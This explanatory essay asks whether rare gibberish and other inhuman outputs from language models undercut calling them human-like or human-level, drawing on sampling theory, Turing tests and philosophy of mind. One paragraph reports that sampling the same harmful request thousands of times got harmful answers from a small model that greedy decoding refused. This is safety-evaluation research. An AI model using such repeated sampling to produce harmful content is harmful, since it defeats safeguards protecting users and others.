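# Rare inhuman outputs of language models and the judgement of humanlikeness

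## What the tail of a model's behaviour is, and what human-like and human-level mean

In August 2026 a user asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to generate a PDF. Grok replied with several paragraphs of unrelated words, beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets", according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026).

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, work by continuing text. Most of what they write could pass for the work of a person. Occasionally, though, a model produces gibberish (text without recoverable meaning), repeats a phrase until a length limit stops it, or makes a mistake that no person would make. An output is called inhuman here if nobody would expect it from a competent speaker in that situation, whether or not it contains a factual error. People disagree about whether a model with such lapses should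 be called "human-like" or "human-level". Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how often the lapses happen and whether people have anything similar, but a good deal of it is about what the two terms mean.

### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate, much simpler step picks one token and appends it, and the model computes again with the longer text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The probabilities of all the texts that could follow a prompt make up the model's output distribution for that prompt.

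The picking step can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and the same prompt then yields the same text. Deployed systems mostly sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Suppose the best next token is 1,000 times as probable as some silly one. At T = 1 the odds stay at 1,000 to 1, at 0.7 they become about 19,000 to 1, and at 1.3 about 200 to 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

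A single unsuitable token with a tiny probability is harmless, but there are many such tokens and their probabilities add up. If 50,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in ten million at each step, their combined probability is half a percent, and a 500-token reply will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) attributes the incoherence of text sampled directly from a model's probabilities to this "unreliable tail". Its remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability.

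Models have changed since 2019, and sampling from the tail now harms some much more than others. La Rosa ran thirteen small open-weight models on two sets of 50 questions at several temperatures, with no truncation of this kind. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of completed but wrong answers stayed flat or fell, while the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no gradable answer rose by 26 to 78 points. In three of the six, completed answers were about as accurate as under greedy decoding. This suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from the text breaking down, rather than from the models losing the ability to answer the questions.

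Sampling without truncation also gives every possible text a probability above zero. Any model sampled this way can therefore produce gibberish, so it is more useful to ask how often it does.

### Rare prompts and rare samples

The tail of a model's behaviour is the set of outputs that occur rarely. An output can be rare because its prompt is rare, as when an odd string of characters sends the model into a loop every time but hardly anyone types it. It can also be rare because the model seldom produces it in response to a common prompt, as when thousands of people ask for a birthday poem and one gets nonsense.

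Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, object that safety tests mostly vary the prompt and draw only one or a few outputs from each. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Under greedy decoding, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. This shows that a single draw can miss much of an output distribution, but it doesn't measure how common gibberish is, because a harmful answer may be perfectly human in style.

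Some researchers use greedy decoding because it removes the randomness of sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where all of the rarity comes from the prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do the same for replies of runaway length and for degenerate repetition, which they score by how few of a reply's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. On their account, a tail probability depends on the model, the measure of badness and the distribution of prompts. They generate their prompts by mapping random numbers onto tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in ordinary use. A claim that some percentage of a model's outputs are gibberish is therefore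 incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

The two sources can give the same failure rate and still call for different tests. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt, while another always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. A tester who draws a new random prompt for each sample can't tell them apart by their failure rates. A tester who instead samples each of 100 random prompts 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure from the first model and a 1% chance from the second. A user who gets gibberish from the first model can regenerate the response and almost certainly won't get gibberish again, but the second model will fail on the same prompt however often the user tries.

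Real models seem to fall between these two cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated, for each prompt, the probability that an output shows a given undesired behaviour. Many prompts had a small but nonzero probability, and the few prompts with the highest probabilities often accounted for much of the risk.

### Correct, human-like and human-level

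Correctness and human-likeness are different properties of an output, and either can be present without the other. If a chatbot is asked for the capital of Australia and replies with a fluent paragraph about Sydney, the answer is wrong but human-like, because many people believe that Sydney is the capital. If it replies "Canberra" and then repeats the word until it reaches the length limit, the answer is correct, but no person would have given it.

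Accuracy scores don't separate human-like behaviour from human-level performance. La Rosa's grading, which follows a widely used evaluation framework, counts an output as correct if it states the right answer, even if it then runs on to the length limit. On a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, incoherent text usually contains a number, so the grading program takes the last one and records an ordinary wrong answer. Inhuman outputs can therefore be counted as either right or wrong answers, and a benchmark total doesn't show how many there are.

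Calling a whole system "human-like" means that the pattern of its outputs, including its errors, resembles what people produce. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) defines this resemblance precisely. A coin toss decides whether a text comes from people or from the model, and the best possible judge guesses which. The score is twice the judge's error rate, so 0 means that the judge is always right and 1 means that the judge does no better than chance.

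Gibberish lowers that score, and so does a lack of variety, which a reader of single outputs will not notice. Hashimoto and colleagues tested a model that turned news stories into headlines. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, a version of the score based on human ratings alone rose from 0.58 to 0.92, but the full score, which also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each text, fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Under this definition, suppressing the tail can therefore make individual outputs look more human while making the model's output as a whole less human-like.

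The definition also needs a set of people to compare with. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on the fifteenth revision write very differently. A model could also match people in one setting and depart from them in the next. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) defines a strict form of imitation, in which the two output distributions must nearly coincide over any distribution of contexts, but concedes that there is no good way to test this because there can be infinitely many contexts. In practice, calling a model "human-like" means that its output resembles that of a particular group of people on the prompts that were tested.

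A system is "human-level" if it can do the tasks in question as well as a person, by whatever method. A pocket calculator multiplies far above human level but is not human-like. A program that reproduced a weak student's essays, misspellings included, would be very human-like but would write worse than most adults. Correctness bears much more directly on whether a system is human-level than likeness does, because being able to do a task mostly means getting it right. But correctness is a property of one answer, while ability is a property of the system, so a person can give one wrong answer and still be competent. It is harder to say whether a model that produces one burst of gibberish should still count as competent.

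### One gibberish output in 10,000

Suppose a model's outputs exactly match those of some human writer, except that 1 in 10,000 is gibberish the writer would never produce. This failure rate, ε, is 0.0001. Real models also differ from people in other ways, but the example isolates the tail from those differences.

Show a judge one output, with model and human equally likely to have written it. Schnell sets out the standard result. The judge does best by naming whichever source gives the text the higher probability, and the lowest possible error rate is then

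½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. Here it equals ε, so the best judge errs 49.995% of the time and is right 50.005% of the time. The reasoning also works without the formula. The judge says "model" on seeing gibberish and "human" otherwise, which is right for every human text and for one model text in 10,000. On the scale of Hashimoto and colleagues the model scores 0.9999.

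Average ability hardly moves either. If the human writer answers 90% of some set of questions correctly, the model answers 89.991%.

The picture changes with the number of outputs. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n outputs is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Now let the judge see all n outputs, knowing that they share one source:

| Outputs seen (n) | Chance that the model's outputs include gibberish | How often the best judge is right |
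|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 50.005% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 82% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 97.5% |

This is an instance of a general result. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and machine distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between n independent samples of each approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. However small ε is, the best judge will identify the model given enough outputs.

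Tests with human judges are much smaller than that. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a version of Turing's imitation game played in Finland, in which judges gave 36 final verdicts on whether they faced a model, and 17 were correct. A test with 200 replies from the one-in-10,000 model would contain gibberish only about 2% of the time. Even a test with 10,000 replies would contain none 37% of the time, so finding no gibberish can only put an upper bound on the failure rate.

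This calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they come in bursts, for example because one faulty server produces all of them within an hour, the long-run average stays the same but a short test is even more likely to miss them. The rate can also vary across prompts. Jones and colleagues replace the single ε with a separate probability p for each prompt, and the chance of at least one failure becomes 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms.

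The expected number of failures can be calculated from the average failure rate alone, without either assumption. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion outputs a day, the model in the example would produce about 100,000 pieces of gibberish daily, and people would share screenshots of some of them. The same model can therefore pass a short test and still fail in public every day.

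People disagree about whether a model is human-like, or human-level, if it matches a person 9,999 times and then produces something no person would. Some would call it human-like if hardly anyone can tell it from a person in ordinary use, and they think such a rare lapse should barely count. Others think the lapse is better evidence than the typical behaviour, because a failure no person would make suggests that the model was working in an unhuman way all along, even when its answers looked right. A third view is that intelligence and likeness to humans are separate, so gibberish shows that a system is unlike a person but leaves open how intelligent it is.

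## The case for judging a model by its typical behaviour

Judging a model by its typical behaviour is much like how people judge one another. A translator who garbles one sentence in a long career is still competent, and a friend who talks nonsense while coming round from an anaesthetic is still a speaker of English. On this view, a model that writes like a person 9,999 times in 10,000 is human-like, and it is human-level if it also does the person's work as well as the person does. The one bad output is a defect for engineers to fix and has little bearing on whether the model is human-like or human-level.

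### Turing's average interrogator

The view goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he predicted that within about fifty years an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those figures are a separate prediction, not the pass mark for the game.

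The criterion and the forecast are average-case standards, because they count wrong decisions over many games. Neither requires the machine to avoid obvious lapses. Suppose a machine breaks into gibberish in 40% of its games, and the interrogator spots it at once. In the rest it is indistinguishable from a person, so the interrogator can only guess. The interrogator is then right in 70% of the games (the 40% plus half of the other 60%), and the machine meets the forecast.

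Turing also discussed an objection raised in his day, that machines would give themselves away by making too few errors. An interrogator could set some sums and recognise the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample dialogues contains such a mistake, though he doesn't remark on it. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and a person would get Turing's answer by forgetting to carry from the tens column.

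Turing expected a mechanical fault to show up as "an unsuitable decision" about which kind of mistake to put in. This comes close to the idea of an inhuman output, an error that exposes the machine because no person would make it. But Turing didn't think such faults counted against machine thought. He distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine that is working properly types something false. He noted that philosophers like to ignore the first kind.

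Gibberish from a language model doesn't fit this distinction well. If a faulty server scrambles a reply, that is an error of functioning, and it seems reasonable to ignore it when judging what the model can do. But a model that samples a very improbable token is working as its engineers designed it to. The gibberish that follows has no recoverable meaning, so it isn't a false conclusion either, and discounting it requires some other reason.

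Some critics argued from mathematical logic that every digital computer must get certain questions wrong. Turing answered that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much satisfaction in this. He also treated the imitation game only as evidence that a machine can think, not that it can't. He acknowledged a very strong objection to the game, that a machine might play badly because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. He thought this need not trouble anybody if a machine could be built that played well. By the same reasoning, losing a game through a burst of gibberish would not show that a machine couldn't think.

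### Five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5

Language models now do well at Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two preregistered experiments, with 126 and 158 participants, for a total of 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator chatted for five minutes with another participant and a computer system, side by side, and then said which was the person. In some games the researchers used a persona prompt to have the model play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

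Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games with that prompt, and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B in 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 reached 36%. The two baseline systems did worse, with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA at 23% and GPT-4o at 21%. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 were therefore right 27% of the time with the persona and 64% without it, both within Turing's forecast of at most 70%.

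These results almost exclusively measure typical behaviour. Suppose a system sends ten messages per game and one message in 10,000 is gibberish. All 1,023 games together would contain about one such message, which could change the result of only one game. The experiment would therefore give this system practically the same score as one that never produces gibberish. This is not a problem for someone who thinks rare lapses hardly matter, but the 73% is not evidence that they don't occur.

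A perfect copy of the human participants would score 50%, not 73%, because interrogators would have no way to tell them apart. Interrogators who picked GPT-4.5 as often as they did must have noticed some difference and misread it. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the people did. That is a kind of human-likeness, but it is different from the match between output distributions that Hashimoto and colleagues measure.

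The prompt has a large effect in other experiments too. *Who are you?* contrasts the 73% with an earlier study by the same two researchers, in which GPT-4 with their best prompt succeeded in 49.7% of games, against 66% for human participants. In another version of the test, described in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to only one partner. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. So "human-like" describes a model together with its instructions, and a verdict on one persona may not apply to the same model acting as an ordinary assistant.

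Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) later ran similar tests at a larger scale. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, they report 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges. The tests covered conversation and other tasks, such as captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. They found that the gap between people and machines is narrowing.

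The evidence that longer conversations expose a model is weak at the lengths tested so far. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human group discussions from ones that GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B had generated. Length had no significant overall effect on their success (p = 0.36). In a second analysis that treated each length as a separate category, success rose up to a length of 8 and then fell, but only the result at 8 was significant.

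The game also measures likeness to people more than ability, so judging whether a model is human-level requires a different kind of evidence. In their 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen analysed the strategies and reasons that interrogators gave, and concluded that stylistic, social and emotional cues mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense.

### Inferring ability from behaviour

In the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who are two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, answer the title's question with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. "Almost" refers to the range of tasks. The definition doesn't specify how often a system must succeed at each one, so whether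 rare failures count against a model depends on the success rate one requires.

Chen and colleagues look at what people demand of each other. Johnson's University of California article about their essay lists four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require. It doesn't have to be perfect, since few people have perfect knowledge even of their own specialities. It doesn't have to cover every task, since no individual does. It also doesn't have to resemble human intelligence or exceed it. Chen and colleagues add that companies sometimes demand perfect reliability for commercial reasons, which is more than anybody expects of an individual person. A business may be right to refuse a system that fails once in 10,000 times, but on their account it is judging how useful the system is to the business.

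Chen and colleagues base their positive argument on behaviour. They write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that nobody looks inside another person's head to check for understanding. People infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and evidence accumulates without any single test settling the matter. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. If someone solves hard problems in mathematics, writes a decent story and gives sensible practical advice, general intelligence explains all of it better than coincidence does. According to Johnson, the essay sorts the evidence into levels. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models have reached both. They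 reserve a third level for revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

On this reasoning, a rare lapse is only a small part of the evidence. Someone who had read 9,999 good replies and one page of nonsense would still need to explain the good replies, and a lack of ability explains them very badly. A better explanation would be that the system has the ability and something occasionally interferes with it. That inference is sound, but how far it extends depends on how similar the tested tasks are to the untested ones. In people, ability at one task often predicts ability at similar ones, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that this isn't so for AI. If that is right, the same number of successes supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a person. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise objects that success on benchmarks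 doesn't entail general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues reply to the complaint that models "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods. They say that this is becoming less common, and that it wouldn't disqualify a model anyway, because people also have false memories, biases and illusions and often assert them confidently. The comparison works well for a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, but less well for one that repeats "Canberra" until it reaches the length limit, because a false memory isn't much like an endless loop. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that models can make mistakes completely different in type from human ones.

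Chen and colleagues can still appeal to their claim that intelligence need not resemble the human kind. They can use it to defend the description "human-level", but not "human-like". Anyone who relies on it concedes that the gibberish is evidence that the model differs from people, and denies only that this difference counts against the model's intelligence.

Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes an older, similar argument by comparing language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for any sort of calculation, even though today's computers are far faster and more reliable and have far more memory. The comparison shows that a general system can be unreliable, but whether language models are general needs separate evidence.

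### Slips and missing abilities

The distinction Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s between competence and performance helps to explain how a system could have an ability and still fail to show it. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance is the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limits of memory all affect performance. Someone who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" still knows how English verbs agree with their subjects, and will usually correct the sentence if a listener repeats it. The slip reveals something about how people produce sentences, but it is poor evidence that the speaker doesn't know the rule.

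The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines need the same distinction, because a machine may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) offers advice on making such comparisons fair.

For language models, the distinction fits some inhuman outputs much better than others. A model may give almost all of its probability to sensible continuations but happen to draw a silly token, after which the text becomes incoherent. It seems right to call this a failure of performance, since the probabilities were good and only the draw was unlucky. La Rosa's results support this reading for three small models, whose completed answers stayed about as accurate. Sampling again will usually produce a normal reply, much as a person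 gets a sentence right at the second attempt.

It is harder to excuse a model that fails on some rare prompt every time, even under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the token the model rates most probable, so the nonsense can't be blamed on an unlucky sample. The claim that the prompt "interferes" with an ability the model has needs separate evidence of that ability, such as correct answers when the tester rephrases the question. Without such evidence, a defender could attribute every failure to performance rather than to a lack of ability, and no observation would count against the model.

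Writing about GPT-3 in 2020, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that sampling from a model can show that it has some piece of knowledge, but a failed sample can't show that the knowledge is missing, because a better prompt might have brought it out. If a model proves a difficult theorem that appears nowhere in its training data, it can prove theorems of that sort, however many bad attempts came before. This is a good reason not to infer from one burst of gibberish that a model lacks an ability. But the argument only concerns whether a model can do something at all, and showing that it usually does requires counting successes and failures.

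GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, provided an argument for judging a model by its typical behaviour. Psychologists had long judged computer models of language partly by their mistakes. A child who has learned the rule for the English past tense may apply it to an irregular verb and say "I eated it". Neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s tended to produce odd blends such as "ated", which critics took as a sign that the networks had learned something different from what children learn. GPT-2 was a doubtful case by that standard, because informal attempts to give it a version of the "wug test", which asks for the plural or past tense of an invented word, had equivocal results. Yet it wrote long, well-formed English sentences in many styles, with irregular verbs in their correct forms.

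The argument is that a model's ability to write fluent prose is real even if the model behaves strangely in rare cases. GPT-2 suggested that a system can write fluently without being able to handle a made-up word as a child does. Before GPT-2, it was natural to assume that any system with the first ability would have the second, because in people they go together. If they can be separated, strange behaviour in rare cases is only weak evidence against a model's ability to write fluently, and a theory that treats it as strong evidence is wrong about what fluent writing requires.

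Some early enthusiasts also thought the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2, was especially suited to language in a way that might even reveal something about the brain. That now looks much less likely. Two OpenAI papers in 2020 suggested that an older design might behave similarly with far more data and computing power, and that what researchers had learned about transformers from text also held for images, video and mathematics. The separation of fluent writing from edge cases still holds because it doesn't depend on the design, but it supports only a claim about ability. A system that writes fluently but stumbles over "wug" is, judging by that failure, less like a person than one that handles both.

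### A machine that stores every conversation

All these arguments rely on inferring what a system can do or understand from its behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that this inference can fail. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour, and the machine stores them all. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all the lines so far and again types the next one. It would pass every hour-long Turing test by looking up its replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

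The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the same objection to Chen and colleagues in the discussion at Daily Nous. He accepts that people attribute intelligence to one another by inference to the best explanation, but says the inference should use all available information, including the fact that other people have human brains. A quick look is enough to tell that a piece of fruit in a shop grew on a plant, unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

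People usually cite Block's machine against average-case tests, but it is an equally strong objection to worst-case tests. The machine never produces gibberish during its hour of conversation, so if it shows that a high rate of good replies doesn't prove intelligence, it also shows that a complete absence of bad ones doesn't. Someone who accepts the example has a reason to look at how a model works, but not to treat its failures as better behavioural evidence than its successes.

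Part of the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's 2007 reply to Block concerns size. If the interrogator can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there are 10⁸¹ possible sequences after 27 turns. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. No physical machine could store a reply to each sequence, so a system of realistic size that keeps up a long, unpredictable conversation must be working out its replies in some way.

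A system without the ability might instead pass by luck, but a longer test makes that very unlikely. If it has an even chance of producing a sensible reply each time, it will produce 40 in a row about once in a trillion attempts. Shieber compared the Turing test to an interactive proof, a procedure in computer science in which a checker keeps asking unpredictable questions until a bluffer has almost no chance of passing. Passing is then very strong evidence of a general ability, though it doesn't make the ability logically certain.

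Maudlin thinks size is irrelevant. He argues that once it is clear that an unintelligent system could in principle behave in the right way, how large it must be is an open question, and that language models prove it can be fairly small. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Shieber's reply deals with systems that normally fail but pass by luck, whereas a model with a tail normally succeeds and occasionally fails. The model that fails once in 10,000 replies has a 99.6% chance of giving 40 good replies in a row. If it does so, and the chance of failure is the same at each reply, the tester can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 93% of the time. But a model that fails once in 200 replies could easily do the same. A test can therefore be long enough to rule out luck and still be far too short to reveal a rare failure.

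Lengthening the test changes what it measures. Over 100,000 replies, the one-in-10,000 model is nearly certain to fail at least once, so a rule that forbids any lapse would reject it, along with any person who dozed off at the keyboard. A tester who wants to measure ability has to allow some proportion of bad replies. Shieber's reasoning still works with that allowance, because a system that is right half the time by chance won't reach 99.99% over a long test, and a table of conversations is hardly any smaller if its makers leave out one in every 10,000. But a table of common questions could do well in everyday use, where people often ask the same things, so the interrogator must be free to ask unusual ones.

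Rare gibberish therefore doesn't make luck or simple storage plausible again as an explanation of the other 9,999 outputs. But some ways of working out a reply may give the same results as a person's on nearly every prompt and fail on a few. Shieber's argument doesn't rule those out, and we couldn't distinguish them from the human way by collecting more good replies.

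## The case for judging a model by its inhuman failures

People who give great weight to a model's inhuman failures rely on two easily confused arguments. The first is diagnostic: a failure is evidence about how the model works. Many different processes can produce a passable birthday poem, so the poem reveals little about which one produced it, but a bizarre mistake may be consistent with only a few. The second is definitional: being intelligent partly means coping reliably with whatever comes up, so a system that breaks down on odd inputs is less intelligent for that reason alone, whatever its inner workings.

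### What one strange error can reveal

The diagnostic argument is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the odds between two hypotheses in the light of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if human-like) / P(evidence if rival)

Suppose a human-like process makes a certain error once in 100,000 outputs, while a rival process that produces the same ordinary text by other means makes it once in 10,000. The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 1 to 10, so seeing one such error divides the odds on "human-like" by ten. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour (80%) should end at 4 to 10 (29%). The shift would be the same if both rates were a thousand times lower, because only their ratio matters, so the error's rarity is not an objection to this argument.

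Each ordinary output is weak evidence for the human-like hypothesis. It has a probability of 99.999% under that hypothesis and 99.99% under the rival, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.00009. Together, 9,999 ordinary outputs multiply them by about 2.5. Someone who starts at odds of 4 to 1 and finds one error in 10,000 outputs should therefore end at roughly even odds.

This assumes that the reader sees a random sample of outputs. Screenshots on social media are not a random sample, because people post failures rather than ordinary replies. At a billion outputs a day, the human-like process would make the error 10,000 times and the rival 100,000 times. Somebody would post one in either case, so the likelihood ratio of the screenshot is about 1. A posted failure is strong evidence only if a human-like process would practically never produce it, even in billions of attempts.

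Errors can also make a model look more human. One programmer had an OpenAI model predict the output of a short Python session that set a to 3 and b to 5, then swapped them. The model predicted that a divided by b would be 1.0 instead of 1.67, and got the answer right only after first predicting the value of b. To the programmer, this looked like the mistake of someone who wasn't paying much attention. Glitch tokens, which are odd strings that set off bizarre replies in some models, had the opposite effect, making the programmer more inclined to see human behaviour as one of many behaviours a model can show. But the programmer had seen few such failures in normal use.

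The Python example also shows how hard the ratio is to estimate. A person who missed the swap would more naturally answer 0.6, which is 3 divided by 5. Whether 1.0 counts as a human slip depends on how often people would give that answer, and nobody had checked.

### Questions about breakfast cereal

An interrogator can pick questions on which people and machines are likely to differ, instead of waiting for a rare failure. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people acquire by living. The day before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. They also rate dry leaves as hiding places and purses as weapons. The interrogator then asks the two players the same questions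 and identifies as human the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average.

French thought that "Flugblogs" would do badly as a cereal because it calls up "flub", "thug", "ugly" and "blob", whereas "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly". A machine couldn't look up these invented names, and there are too many possible ones for anyone to program in the answers.

A judge can identify a machine even if none of its answers is absurd. French suggested fifty to a hundred questions. If fifty independent answers each favour "machine" by only 1.1 to 1, together they favour it by about 117 to 1.

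French concluded that only a computer that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, countered that statistics about text could supply suitable answers. His program searched 350 million web pages for words that occur together. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple questions because it missed how the words in a question relate to each other and to their context. That objection is much weaker against language models, which do use context. Zhang and colleagues also found the gap narrowing on word association, among other tasks.

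French thought a machine could fail his questions and still be intelligent. He imagined a being just like a person except that its eyes were on its knees. Riding a bicycle or walking down a crowded hallway would be a very different experience for it, so its associations would reveal that it wasn't human, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. He also imagined islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly, and who accept that a machine can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. A helicopter would fail their test. Failing French's questions could therefore be strong evidence that a machine is unlike a person without being good evidence that it is less able.

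### Grape juice and GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Davis drew a much stronger conclusion from strange outputs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the openings of short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer has stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the lawyer decide to wear the bathing suit to court.

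Marcus and Davis inferred from these errors how the model works. In their view, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead because such phrases often follow sentences like the ones in the prompt, and a system that understood juice would have worked out that the mixture was safe. They thought the model had learned how words relate to other words and nothing about the world. If so, its sensible outputs would reflect no more understanding of the world than its silly ones.

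Critics replied that the prompts read like fiction. A story that mentions a mysterious addition to a drink and a narrator who can't smell it is probably about a poisoning, and a human writer might well have killed the drinker too. In another prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already unrealistic. If people would often continue these stories in equally strange ways, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the outputs are weak evidence about the process.

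The way Marcus and Davis chose their prompts also limits what their results can show. Their full list has 157 examples, which they graded as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They designed the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that got reasonable answers there and kept no record of them. They acknowledged that this made the totals essentially meaningless.

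Marcus and Davis had a better reply to the objection that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along. GPT-3 did correctly choose "safe" when they presented the juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they answered that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on the model, whatever explains its errors.

### Asking people the same questions

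The GPT-3 tests had no group of people answering the same prompts, but Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) included one in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight features of grammar, and half were ungrammatical. Two versions of GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT each judged every sentence ten times, for a total of 2,400 judgements.

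The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They answered "yes" to 75% of the questions, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. When a model judged the same sentence ten times, it gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times on average. Eighty native speakers each judged ten of the sentences ten times. On grammatical sentences they didn't differ significantly from the models, but on ungrammatical ones they were much more accurate and more consistent. Unlike the models, they also improved as the sentences were repeated.

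Dentella and colleagues argued that people's answers vary because they get tired, lose concentration or press the wrong key. Since none of this affects models, they reasoned, a model that had learned the rules should be at least as consistent as a person. This argument overlooks sampling. The researchers used the default settings, and a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will, if sampled at a temperature of 1, answer "no" about twice in ten tries even though its probabilities never change. The varying answers show that the models gave some probability to both "yes" and "no", but not that those probabilities were unstable.

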